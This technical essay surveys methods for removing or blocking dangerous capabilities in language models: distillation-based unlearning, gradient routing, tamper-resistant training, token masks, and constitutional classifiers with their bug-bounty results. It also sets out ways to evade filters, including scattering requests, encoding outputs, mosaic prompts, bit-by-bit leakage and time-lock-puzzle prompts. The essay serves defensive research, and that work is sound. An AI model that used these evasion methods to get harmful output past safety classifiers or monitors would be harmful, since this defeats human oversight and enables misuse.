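Filtering requires a developer to find the dangerous documents before an expensive training run. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tried to get similar protection after the run by using distillation, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce the output probabilities of another (the teacher).

Lee and colleagues began with an ideal case. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another, the teacher, on English alone. Then they trained two students, the bilingual model and one with random initial weights, to copy the teacher on text in both languages. Both came to match the teacher almost perfectly. But when fine-tuned on Korean, the formerly bilingual student learned it much faster than the other student, which learned it about as slowly as the teacher. The same happened with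 arithmetic, where the skills to remove were multiplication and division.

A toy network with two weights, a and b, shows how identical outputs can hide different knowledge. Let its output be ab, and suppose that an output of 5 represents fluent Korean and an output of 0 represents none. The bilingual model has a = 5 and b = 1. The smallest change that brings its output to zero sets b to 0 and leaves a alone. A fresh student might settle at a = b = 0.1, with an output of 0.01. Now fine-tune both models towards 5 with the loss ½(ab − 5)², whose gradients are

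∂L/∂a = b(ab − 5)  and  ∂L/∂b = a(ab − 5)

With a learning rate of 0.01, the formerly bilingual model gets within 10 percent of the target in 8 steps, because the large value of a multiplies every update to b. The fresh student takes more than 80 steps. Training on outputs had stopped the first model from using a without erasing it.

In practice, nobody has a perfect teacher for removing a capability. Lee and colleagues approximated one by applying ordinary unlearning to the original model, then distilled the result into a new network. This student copied the teacher's behaviour without inheriting the weights that held the suppressed skill. It relearned the skill much more slowly than the teacher did, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

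Training a fresh student costs a great deal, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it. Their method, UNDO, gives the student the starting weights

θ = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

where N is random noise, β sets its scale and α sets the amount of damage. With α at 0.6, each weight keeps 40 percent of its value and receives some noise. Distillation then restores the wanted abilities. Higher values of α made relearning slower but the repair longer, and in the language experiment the gain in robustness was roughly proportional to the extra computing. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60 to 80 percent of the computing. It also needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data.

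The results were weaker when Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to a real model, Gemma-2-2B, and tested it on WMDP. UNDO slowed the return of hazardous knowledge, but the model's MMLU score was 4.88 percent lower on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers think they used too little data to repair the model, only 0.015 percent of the amount used in pretraining.

Distillation also can't remove a capability that still shows in the teacher's outputs. In the arithmetic experiments, a student did worse when its teacher had unlearned badly. Many unlearned models still give correct answers when sampled repeatedly, and a student that copies their full output probabilities could learn to do the same.

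### Storing knowledge in weights that can be deleted

A developer can also plan for removal from the start. *Gradient Routing* (2024) proposed controlling which weights learn from which data, so that a chosen kind of knowledge collects in one part of the network. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a version that reserves a few neurons and attention heads in every layer. Text labelled as dangerous passes through the whole network but updates only the reserved weights. For some of the text labelled as safe, the training program switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. All other text trains the network normally. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

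Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. They then fine-tuned it on a mixture that included biology articles until it predicted those articles as well as a model trained on all the data. The table compares their method with filtering and RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles internal activations.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps to catch up | Biology tokens used |
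|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and neighbouring subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| Reserved weights, then deletion | 350 | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7 percent of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. The last three models therefore needed at least 60 percent as much biology text as the full dataset contained, which looks much more like relearning the subject than recovering it. The model treated with RMU needed less than a tenth.

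This method's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates missing labels. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues removed Spanish from a bilingual model but left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as if it had been trained normally on 965,000 tokens of it. Once the reserved weights specialise in Spanish, even unlabelled Spanish text mostly updates them. In the Wikipedia experiment, the method needed about 5 percent more computing to reach the same general performance.

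Roland and colleagues extended the idea with GRAM, which gives every layer a separate module for each sensitive subject. They trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A developer can switch each module on or off, so one training run produces 16 versions of the model. When the labels were complete, switching a module off worked about as well as filtering, and it withstood a small fine-tuning attack far better than an unlearning method did.

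The researchers also removed half the labels. They measured what remained by finding the point in an ordinary model's training when it first predicted the removed subjects equally well. That point came 60 percent of the way through training for GRAM and 85 percent for filtering. GRAM did better, but its result was still far from zero. Much of what helps a model predict a virology paper is general English and general science, which no one wants to delete.

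*An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, Anthropic's account of the work, says the company has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will. Nobody has established whether the later training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot would spread the knowledge back into the shared weights. Someone who downloads a copy from which the developer has deleted the virology module can't recover the module's contents from the file, but someone who steals the complete model, where the module is only turned off, can turn it back on.

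Knowledge seems to be harder to move after pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to move a finished model's hazardous knowledge into new components that a developer can remove. Routing new training examples to those components doesn't remove the knowledge already in the original ones. On the paper's measure of the knowledge left behind, routing alone scored 68.4 percent and the full method scored 64.3 percent.

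*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the same principle to habits a model might acquire during reinforcement learning. When the training program detects an unwanted behaviour, it updates only a removable set of added weights. This addresses what a model tends to do, whatever facts it knows.

### Training a model to resist change

Other methods leave the knowledge in place but are meant to stop anyone from using it. Circuit breakers, which failed against adaptive attacks as mentioned earlier, disrupt the network's internal processing of dangerous text. O'Brien and colleagues' version keeps activations on harmless text close to their original values. On hazardous text, it pushes activations at right angles to their original direction, so that later layers no longer receive the information they normally use. Latent adversarial training strengthens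 this approach by altering the activations during training to provoke the unwanted behaviour, then teaching the model to avoid it anyway.

Filtering had failed to stop models from answering the biology questions when the prompt included the abstract with the answer, but models with circuit breakers still couldn't answer them reliably. However, fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the protection from circuit breakers, though it never undid the protection from filtering. Models with both defences resisted more kinds of attack than models with either one, but none of the models withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt that contained the answer.

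Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a model's weights hard to retrain. TAR, the best-known example, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the model so that the attacks fail. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it was resource-intensive and delicate. They also cite an evaluation by Qi and colleagues, which found, as Che and colleagues had, that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged unrelated abilities.

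Qi and colleagues' criticism applies to more than one method. Training against simulated attacks shows that a model resists similar attacks, but a real attacker can choose different ones. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that small variations in the fine-tuning defeated TAR and a newer method called SEAM. The paper also tests both against attacks without fine-tuning, such as erasing the refusal direction. Both methods' designers had assumed that an attacker would need fine-tuning to put the harmful capability into the model. If the model already has that capability, blocking fine-tuning leaves other ways to reach it.

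*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) presents a method meant to prevent a model from learning a forbidden subject. Many networks use neurons that output zero, or nearly zero, when their input is sufficiently negative. In that range, a small change in the input hardly changes the output, so almost no gradient passes through. The method finds the neurons that would become more active as the model learned the subject and pushes their inputs far below zero. This could slow an attacker who uses ordinary fine-tuning, but someone with the weights doesn't have to train through the sealed neurons.

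Claims of durability are also hard to compare because researchers use different attacks, assumptions and measures. *TamperBench* (2026), which tests 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, describes this as a crisis of evaluation. A claim that a safeguard lasts for 1,000 steps means little without the data, the learning rate and the kind of attack.

### What a model lacks when it never learned the facts

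After perfect filtering or perfect unlearning, a model could still write a true statement by chance, but it would have no way to favour the true text over the false alternatives.

Suppose a procedure has ten steps, each with four options that look equally plausible to someone who doesn't know the subject. Only one of the 4¹⁰ (about a million) possible versions works. A model that lacks the information needed to choose between them writes the working version about once in a million tries. A model that has the information but refuses all but one request in a million produces it just as rarely, but it is right whenever it answers, so a user only has to keep asking until it does. The first model answers every time, but reading any of its answers gives the user no better idea of which version works, so the leakage is zero by Glukhov and colleagues' measure.

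The working version is still in the reachable set of the model that lacks the information, because a user could paste it into the prompt and ask for a copy. But picking out one version in 4¹⁰ takes 20 bits of information, which must come from the prompt if they aren't in the weights. A jailbreak can therefore extract an answer that the attacker doesn't know only if the weights contain the information. Otherwise, the model could produce the answer only by luck, and the attacker would have no way to recognise it.

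Removing knowledge from a model offers less protection when an attacker can check answers quickly. If a program can test each candidate answer in a second, one computer can test a million in less than two weeks. If each test takes a month in a laboratory, the same search is impractical. I therefore expect missing knowledge to protect better against biological misuse than against hacking, where an attacker can often try an idea and see at once whether it works.

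A model may also work out facts that nobody taught it. If a procedure has ten steps, and general knowledge of the field raises the model's chance of choosing correctly at each step from 25 to 50 percent, it gets all ten right about once in 1,000 tries. At 90 percent per step, it succeeds more than a third of the time. A filter can remove every description of the procedure and still leave the textbook science that makes most of the choices obvious. A skill built on general principles is much easier to reconstruct than a stranger's birthday, which nobody can deduce, or the result of an unusual experiment, which may be nearly as hard to guess.

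*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as unsolved the question of when harmless training data can produce a dangerous capability, and how the answer changes as models grow. It also describes filtering as hard in subjects such as cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

Tools are a simpler way to make up for missing knowledge. A filtered model that can search the web may find the document that its developers removed from the training data, and O'Brien and colleagues' test with abstracts suggests that it could use what it found. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the facts are that easy to find, a person could look them up without the model. This is a fair point about single facts, but less convincing for a task that involves finding and combining many papers. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*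 (August 2025), OpenAI trained gpt-oss on tasks related to biological threats and gave it a web browser, to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. The resulting model was still less capable than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" level of biological risk.

Missing information also explains why filtering works better for some harms than for others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds it more effective against broad areas of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove precise facts because they appear in few documents, while a tendency such as rudeness requires no precise knowledge. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to prompt into producing it than models trained on unfiltered data. Without examples of insults, a model still learns the words but has less opportunity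 to learn when not to use them.

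## Hard limits placed outside the trained weights

Developers can also leave a model as it is and use another program to block its outputs. A token mask restricts which tokens the model can write next, and a filter checks prompts, responses or both. Either can give a text a probability of exactly zero, which training cannot do under plain sampling. Specifying what to block is hard because harm is much more difficult to define than a list of forbidden words.

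### Token masks and grammars

A token mask changes the logits after the network has computed them. As *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) defines it, the mask adds zero to the logit of every allowed token and minus infinity to all the others. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so if A is the set of allowed tokens, the softmax becomes

q(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ∈A exp(zⱼ) for tokens in A, and q(i) = 0 for all others

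Top-p and top-k sampling also set some tokens' probabilities to zero, but a prompt can change which tokens they remove. A mask follows a rule written by the developer and removes a forbidden token however high a prompt pushes its logit.

In grammar-constrained decoding, a program tracks the text so far and, at each step, allows only tokens that could lead to a valid text. Developers mostly use it to make a model write valid code or data in a fixed format. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) notes that if this program is exact, every completed text obeys the grammar, but the content may still be wrong, or generation may never finish. A grammar that permits only "approve" and "reject" gives every other string a probability of zero.

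Banning a meaning is harder than banning a token. Suppose a model knows that a surprise party is on Friday, and its developer bans the token "Friday". When a guest asks when the party is, the mask sets that token's probability to zero and divides the other probabilities by their total, following the formula in *(G)I-DLE* (2025). If that total is 0.1, every other token becomes ten times as likely, including any that could begin a paraphrase of "Friday".

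| Next token | Before the ban | After the ban | How the response continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | 90% | 0% | (ends) |
| Fri | 4% | 40% | "day" |
| the | 5% | 50% | "day after Thursday" |
| Sorry | 1% | 10% | a refusal |

The model can still write the banned word "Friday" as "Fri" followed by "day". If the developer also bans "day" after "Fri", the model might write only "Fri". Either way, 90 percent of responses still reveal the day, compared with 99 percent before the ban.

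Masks also distort the relative probabilities of the outputs they allow. Suppose a model starts 60 percent of its texts with A and 40 percent with B, and that 99 percent of the A texts but none of the B texts are forbidden. If a program discards forbidden texts and draws again, only about 1.5 percent of the results start with A. A mask that acts only at the second token still lets 60 percent start with A, then forces them into continuations the model would rarely have produced. According to *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026), this distortion accumulates over a response when little of the model's probability falls on allowed tokens.

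A mask could make a system less safe in some cases. A grammar that doesn't allow refusals gives them a probability of zero. A user who can set the grammar could also force a response to open with agreement, which makes harmful content more likely to follow.

### What a filter removes

If a filter blocks a set of outputs B, the reachable set of the whole system is

R(system) = R(model) \ B

where the backslash means "without". (The system can also output whatever notice it shows when it blocks something.) If H is the set of harmful outputs, the filter misses any reachable output that is in H but not in B, and needlessly blocks any that is in B but not in H. The guarantee covers B, so it protects against harm only as far as B matches H. If a set of instructions has 10³⁰ possible wordings and the filter misses one in a million, 10²⁴ of them remain.

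Filtering inputs gives a weaker guarantee than blocking outputs, because an output stays reachable as long as any permitted prompt can produce it.

Developers can define B exactly with a list of phrases, but they usually train a classifier to recognise harmful text. The classifier is another neural network, and attackers can search for its mistakes. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) used formal verification to look for such mistakes in safety classifiers built on three models, including Llama 3.1 8B. Every classifier would pass some regions of internal vectors that the method counted as harmful. Some of those regions may not correspond to text that someone could type.

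Sometimes the text alone doesn't determine whether an output is harmful. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories for its Claude Fable 5 classifiers. One of them, "high-risk dual use", includes breaking into a system to test its security. This is ordinary professional work if the owner has authorised it and a crime otherwise, and the same response could help with either. A limit based only on text can't separate the two, so Anthropic blocks all such requests until it has better ways to identify legitimate users.

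The classifier also blocks many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier stopped the jailbreak that led to the US government's restrictions in more than 99 percent of cases, but flagged a larger number of harmless coding requests. Fable 5 launched with nearly all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it cut blocked biology requests by about 85 percent. The system sends blocked requests to a less capable model, so users still get an answer.

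### Constitutional classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the method behind these filters. Developers at Anthropic write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, for example, it permits explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then writes requests and responses of each kind. Other programs translate and paraphrase them or rewrite them as jailbreaks, and the developers train classifiers on the results.

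The 2025 system had one classifier for prompts and another for responses. At every token, the response classifier estimated how likely the complete response was to be harmful, and stopped the response if the estimate crossed a threshold. The user kept whatever had already appeared, so the beginnings of blocked responses remained reachable.

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions. They invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One apparent success came from a software error that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the response. The prototype also refused so many harmless requests that people would not have wanted to use it.

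The second version was more practical. With its classifiers, the system refused more than 95 percent of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent without them. Refusals of ordinary user traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computing required rose by 23.7 percent. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty on the first generation found one universal jailbreak.

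Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could exploit the separation between the prompt classifier and the response classifier. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless material so that the prompt classifier missed it, or have the model replace sensitive terms with innocent ones so that the response looked harmless on its own. The replacement, an "exchange classifier", evaluates each response together with its prompt.

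To reduce computation, the final system first screens traffic with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the guarded model's own internal activations. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already produced those activations. It sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

The table compares four systems. A "serious break" is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

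| System | Attack attempts | Serious breaks | User requests refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The cost saving is clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. If the first and last systems were equally easy to break on each attempt, there would still be about a 15 percent chance that the last accounted for at most one of the 14 breaks. Anthropic describes the refusal rate as an 87 percent improvement, which is true relative to the 0.38 percent reported in 2025, but the improvement over the separate classifiers in the table is about a third.

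No attack got the last system to answer all eight questions in half the detail an unguarded model gives. The same was true of the two-stage classifier during its bug bounty, but experts working outside the bounty later used automated tools and a lot of effort to find universal jailbreaks for it.

Anthropic also monitors conversations after the model has responded. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have the model write a short assessment of each conversation. This method flags 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, only about 7 percent of the flags would be correct, so the flagged conversations would need a second check. This monitoring doesn't make any output unreachable, but it can help a company find misuse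 and improve its filters.

### Why a filter cannot always judge meaning

When a model outputs a computer program, a filter may have to judge what the program would do. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *LLM Censorship* that no algorithm can do this for every program. For example, a program might run a calculation and do something harmful only if the calculation finishes. A perfect filter would have to determine whether the calculation ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do in every case. Rice's theorem extends this result to essentially any question about a program's behaviour.

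In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show that when a model can produce every string, a filter that blocks all forbidden outputs and nothing else exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases, but not for a ban on all programs that would perform a harmful action. The argument assumes programs of unlimited length and computers with unlimited memory. If outputs have a maximum length, a perfect filter exists in principle, since someone could list every forbidden output, but it may be impossible to build in practice.

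The theorem doesn't limit how accurate a filter can be on average. For any probability distribution over outputs, a filter can use a finite set of outputs that covers nearly all the probability, pass the permitted outputs in that set and block everything else. This filter never passes a forbidden output and rarely blocks a permitted one. As with the sampling tests described earlier, an attacker can still choose outputs that are rare in that distribution.

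Limits on an AI agent's actions can be exact, unlike limits on text. If the agent has to call a particular function to transfer money, a monitor can stop every such call without predicting what the agent's program will do. Amer and colleagues show that this works if the developer can name the harmful actions and the monitor observes every action and can stop it. Such a monitor doesn't help when the harm is in the text itself.

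Glukhov and colleagues also considered outputs of limited length. Suppose a user tells the model to encode its response in a way the user can decode. A harmless-looking text may then be an encoded harmful one. If the filter forbids every text that the user could decode into a forbidden one, and cannot identify the user's code, it must forbid everything or nothing.

This proof assumes that the model can apply any code the user describes and that the filter checks only the output. An exchange classifier also checks the prompt, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that the strict result doesn't cover such filters. The proof also allows codes tailored to a single text, which a user could construct only if they already had that text. Real models are also less accurate when they disguise their answers. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that made Claude Opus 4 do this, and its score on a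 set of difficult science questions fell from 74 percent to 32 percent under one attack and 49 percent under the other.

Users can also combine harmless pieces into something harmful. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt and give the example of malicious software built from ordinary functions, each requested in a separate conversation. A filter that checks each conversation separately would find nothing harmful to block. For the attack to work, the user must know which pieces to request and how to assemble them. In the extreme case, the pieces are single letters and the user has to know the whole text in advance.

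Even a system with only two permitted outputs can leak information. If "approve" stands for 1 and "reject" for 0, a user could ask for a forbidden text one binary digit at a time. A page of 2,000 characters, at eight digits per character, would take 16,000 requests. The model would have to work out the same text each time and convert it to binary without mistakes, and the prompts would have to get past any input filter.

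### Filters weaker than the model

Companies want a filter to use much less compute than the model it guards. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no such filter on prompts can work. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, an encrypted message that anyone can open, but only after a long calculation.

The best-known puzzle starts with a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two secret primes. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. For example, let the primes be 3 and 11, so n is 33, and let r be 2 and t be 10. Squaring ten times gives 16. The shortcut is to divide 2¹⁰ by (3 − 1)(11 − 1) = 20, which leaves a remainder of 4, and then calculate 2⁴ = 16. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, there is no known way to avoid the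 repeated squaring without them.

In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle whose digits look random. The attacker then has a language model write an innocent-looking prompt, using these digits in place of the random numbers that sampling needs. The guarded model recovers the digits from the choice of words, solves the puzzle and carries out the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.

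The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure, that harmless prompts are varied enough to hide the digits, and that the filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to the model's internals. It also assumes a model built to decode such prompts. Ball and colleagues admit this is contrived, but reply that theoretical weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. The linear probe in Anthropic's newer system falls outside the theorem because it reads activations the model has already computed.

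Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters on outputs, even filters that run for longer than the model. In their proof, the harm in a response depends on a hidden puzzle that no efficient filter can solve. The result might apply to a plan whose consequences nobody can foresee, but it is less relevant to dangerous instructions, which a person must be able to understand and use.

### What a certified defence covers

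Most filters are supported only by test results, but *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents one with a proof. Its method, erase-and-check, applies an ordinary filter for harmful prompts to the full prompt, then to the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on, with up to d tokens removed. If the filter flags any version, the system rejects the prompt.

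Suppose the filter flags a harmful request and an attacker adds a suffix of 15 tokens. With d at 20, one of the 21 versions is the original request, so the system must reject the prompt whatever the suffix contains. The certificate covers any request the filter already flags, followed by at most d extra tokens, which includes the 20-token suffixes that Zou and colleagues used. It doesn't cover longer suffixes, rewordings, translations, changed characters or requests that the filter misses even without a suffix.

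The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's detection rate on plain harmful requests. On a standard set, that rate was 92 percent with Llama 2 as the filter and 100 percent with a small classifier trained on examples from the same set. With d at 20, the Llama 2 filter let through 97 percent of safe prompts and the classifier let through 98 percent.

The number of checks grows quickly as the certificate covers more kinds of attack. For a 100-token prompt with d = 20, the suffix certificate takes 21 checks. If the attacker can insert one block of tokens anywhere, it takes about 1,800. If the attacker can scatter 20 tokens throughout the prompt, it takes about 7 × 10²⁰, which is impossible in practice.

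### Relying on filters or on training

Filters are easier to change than models. After the Fable 5 jailbreak, Anthropic retrained the classifier in less than three weeks and didn't have to retrain Fable 5 itself. A filter also adds a second obstacle. If a model complied with one jailbreak attempt in 100 and its filter missed one harmful response in 100, one attempt in 10,000 would succeed, provided the two failed independently. The real rate may be higher, because a disguise that gets a request past the model's safety training may also get it past the filter.

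Training works wherever the model runs, while a filter protects only the traffic that passes through it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports a gap in filter coverage that lasted 11 months. Training can also teach a model to give a safe, useful answer to a borderline request, which a filter can only block or pass on. Ball and colleagues argue that judgment has to be part of the model, because an outside filter cannot always recognise what a more capable system is doing.

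Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 show how much can depend on filters. Anthropic built both on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted cybersecurity partners. The capabilities that Fable 5's classifiers block are therefore still in its weights, and anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the classifiers.

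Anyone who downloads an open-weight model chooses the program that runs it, and can leave out the masks, filters and monitoring. Refusal training changes the weights themselves, so it still affects people who use the model as released, although it is easy to remove. A developer who plans to release weights therefore has more reason to keep dangerous knowledge out of them.
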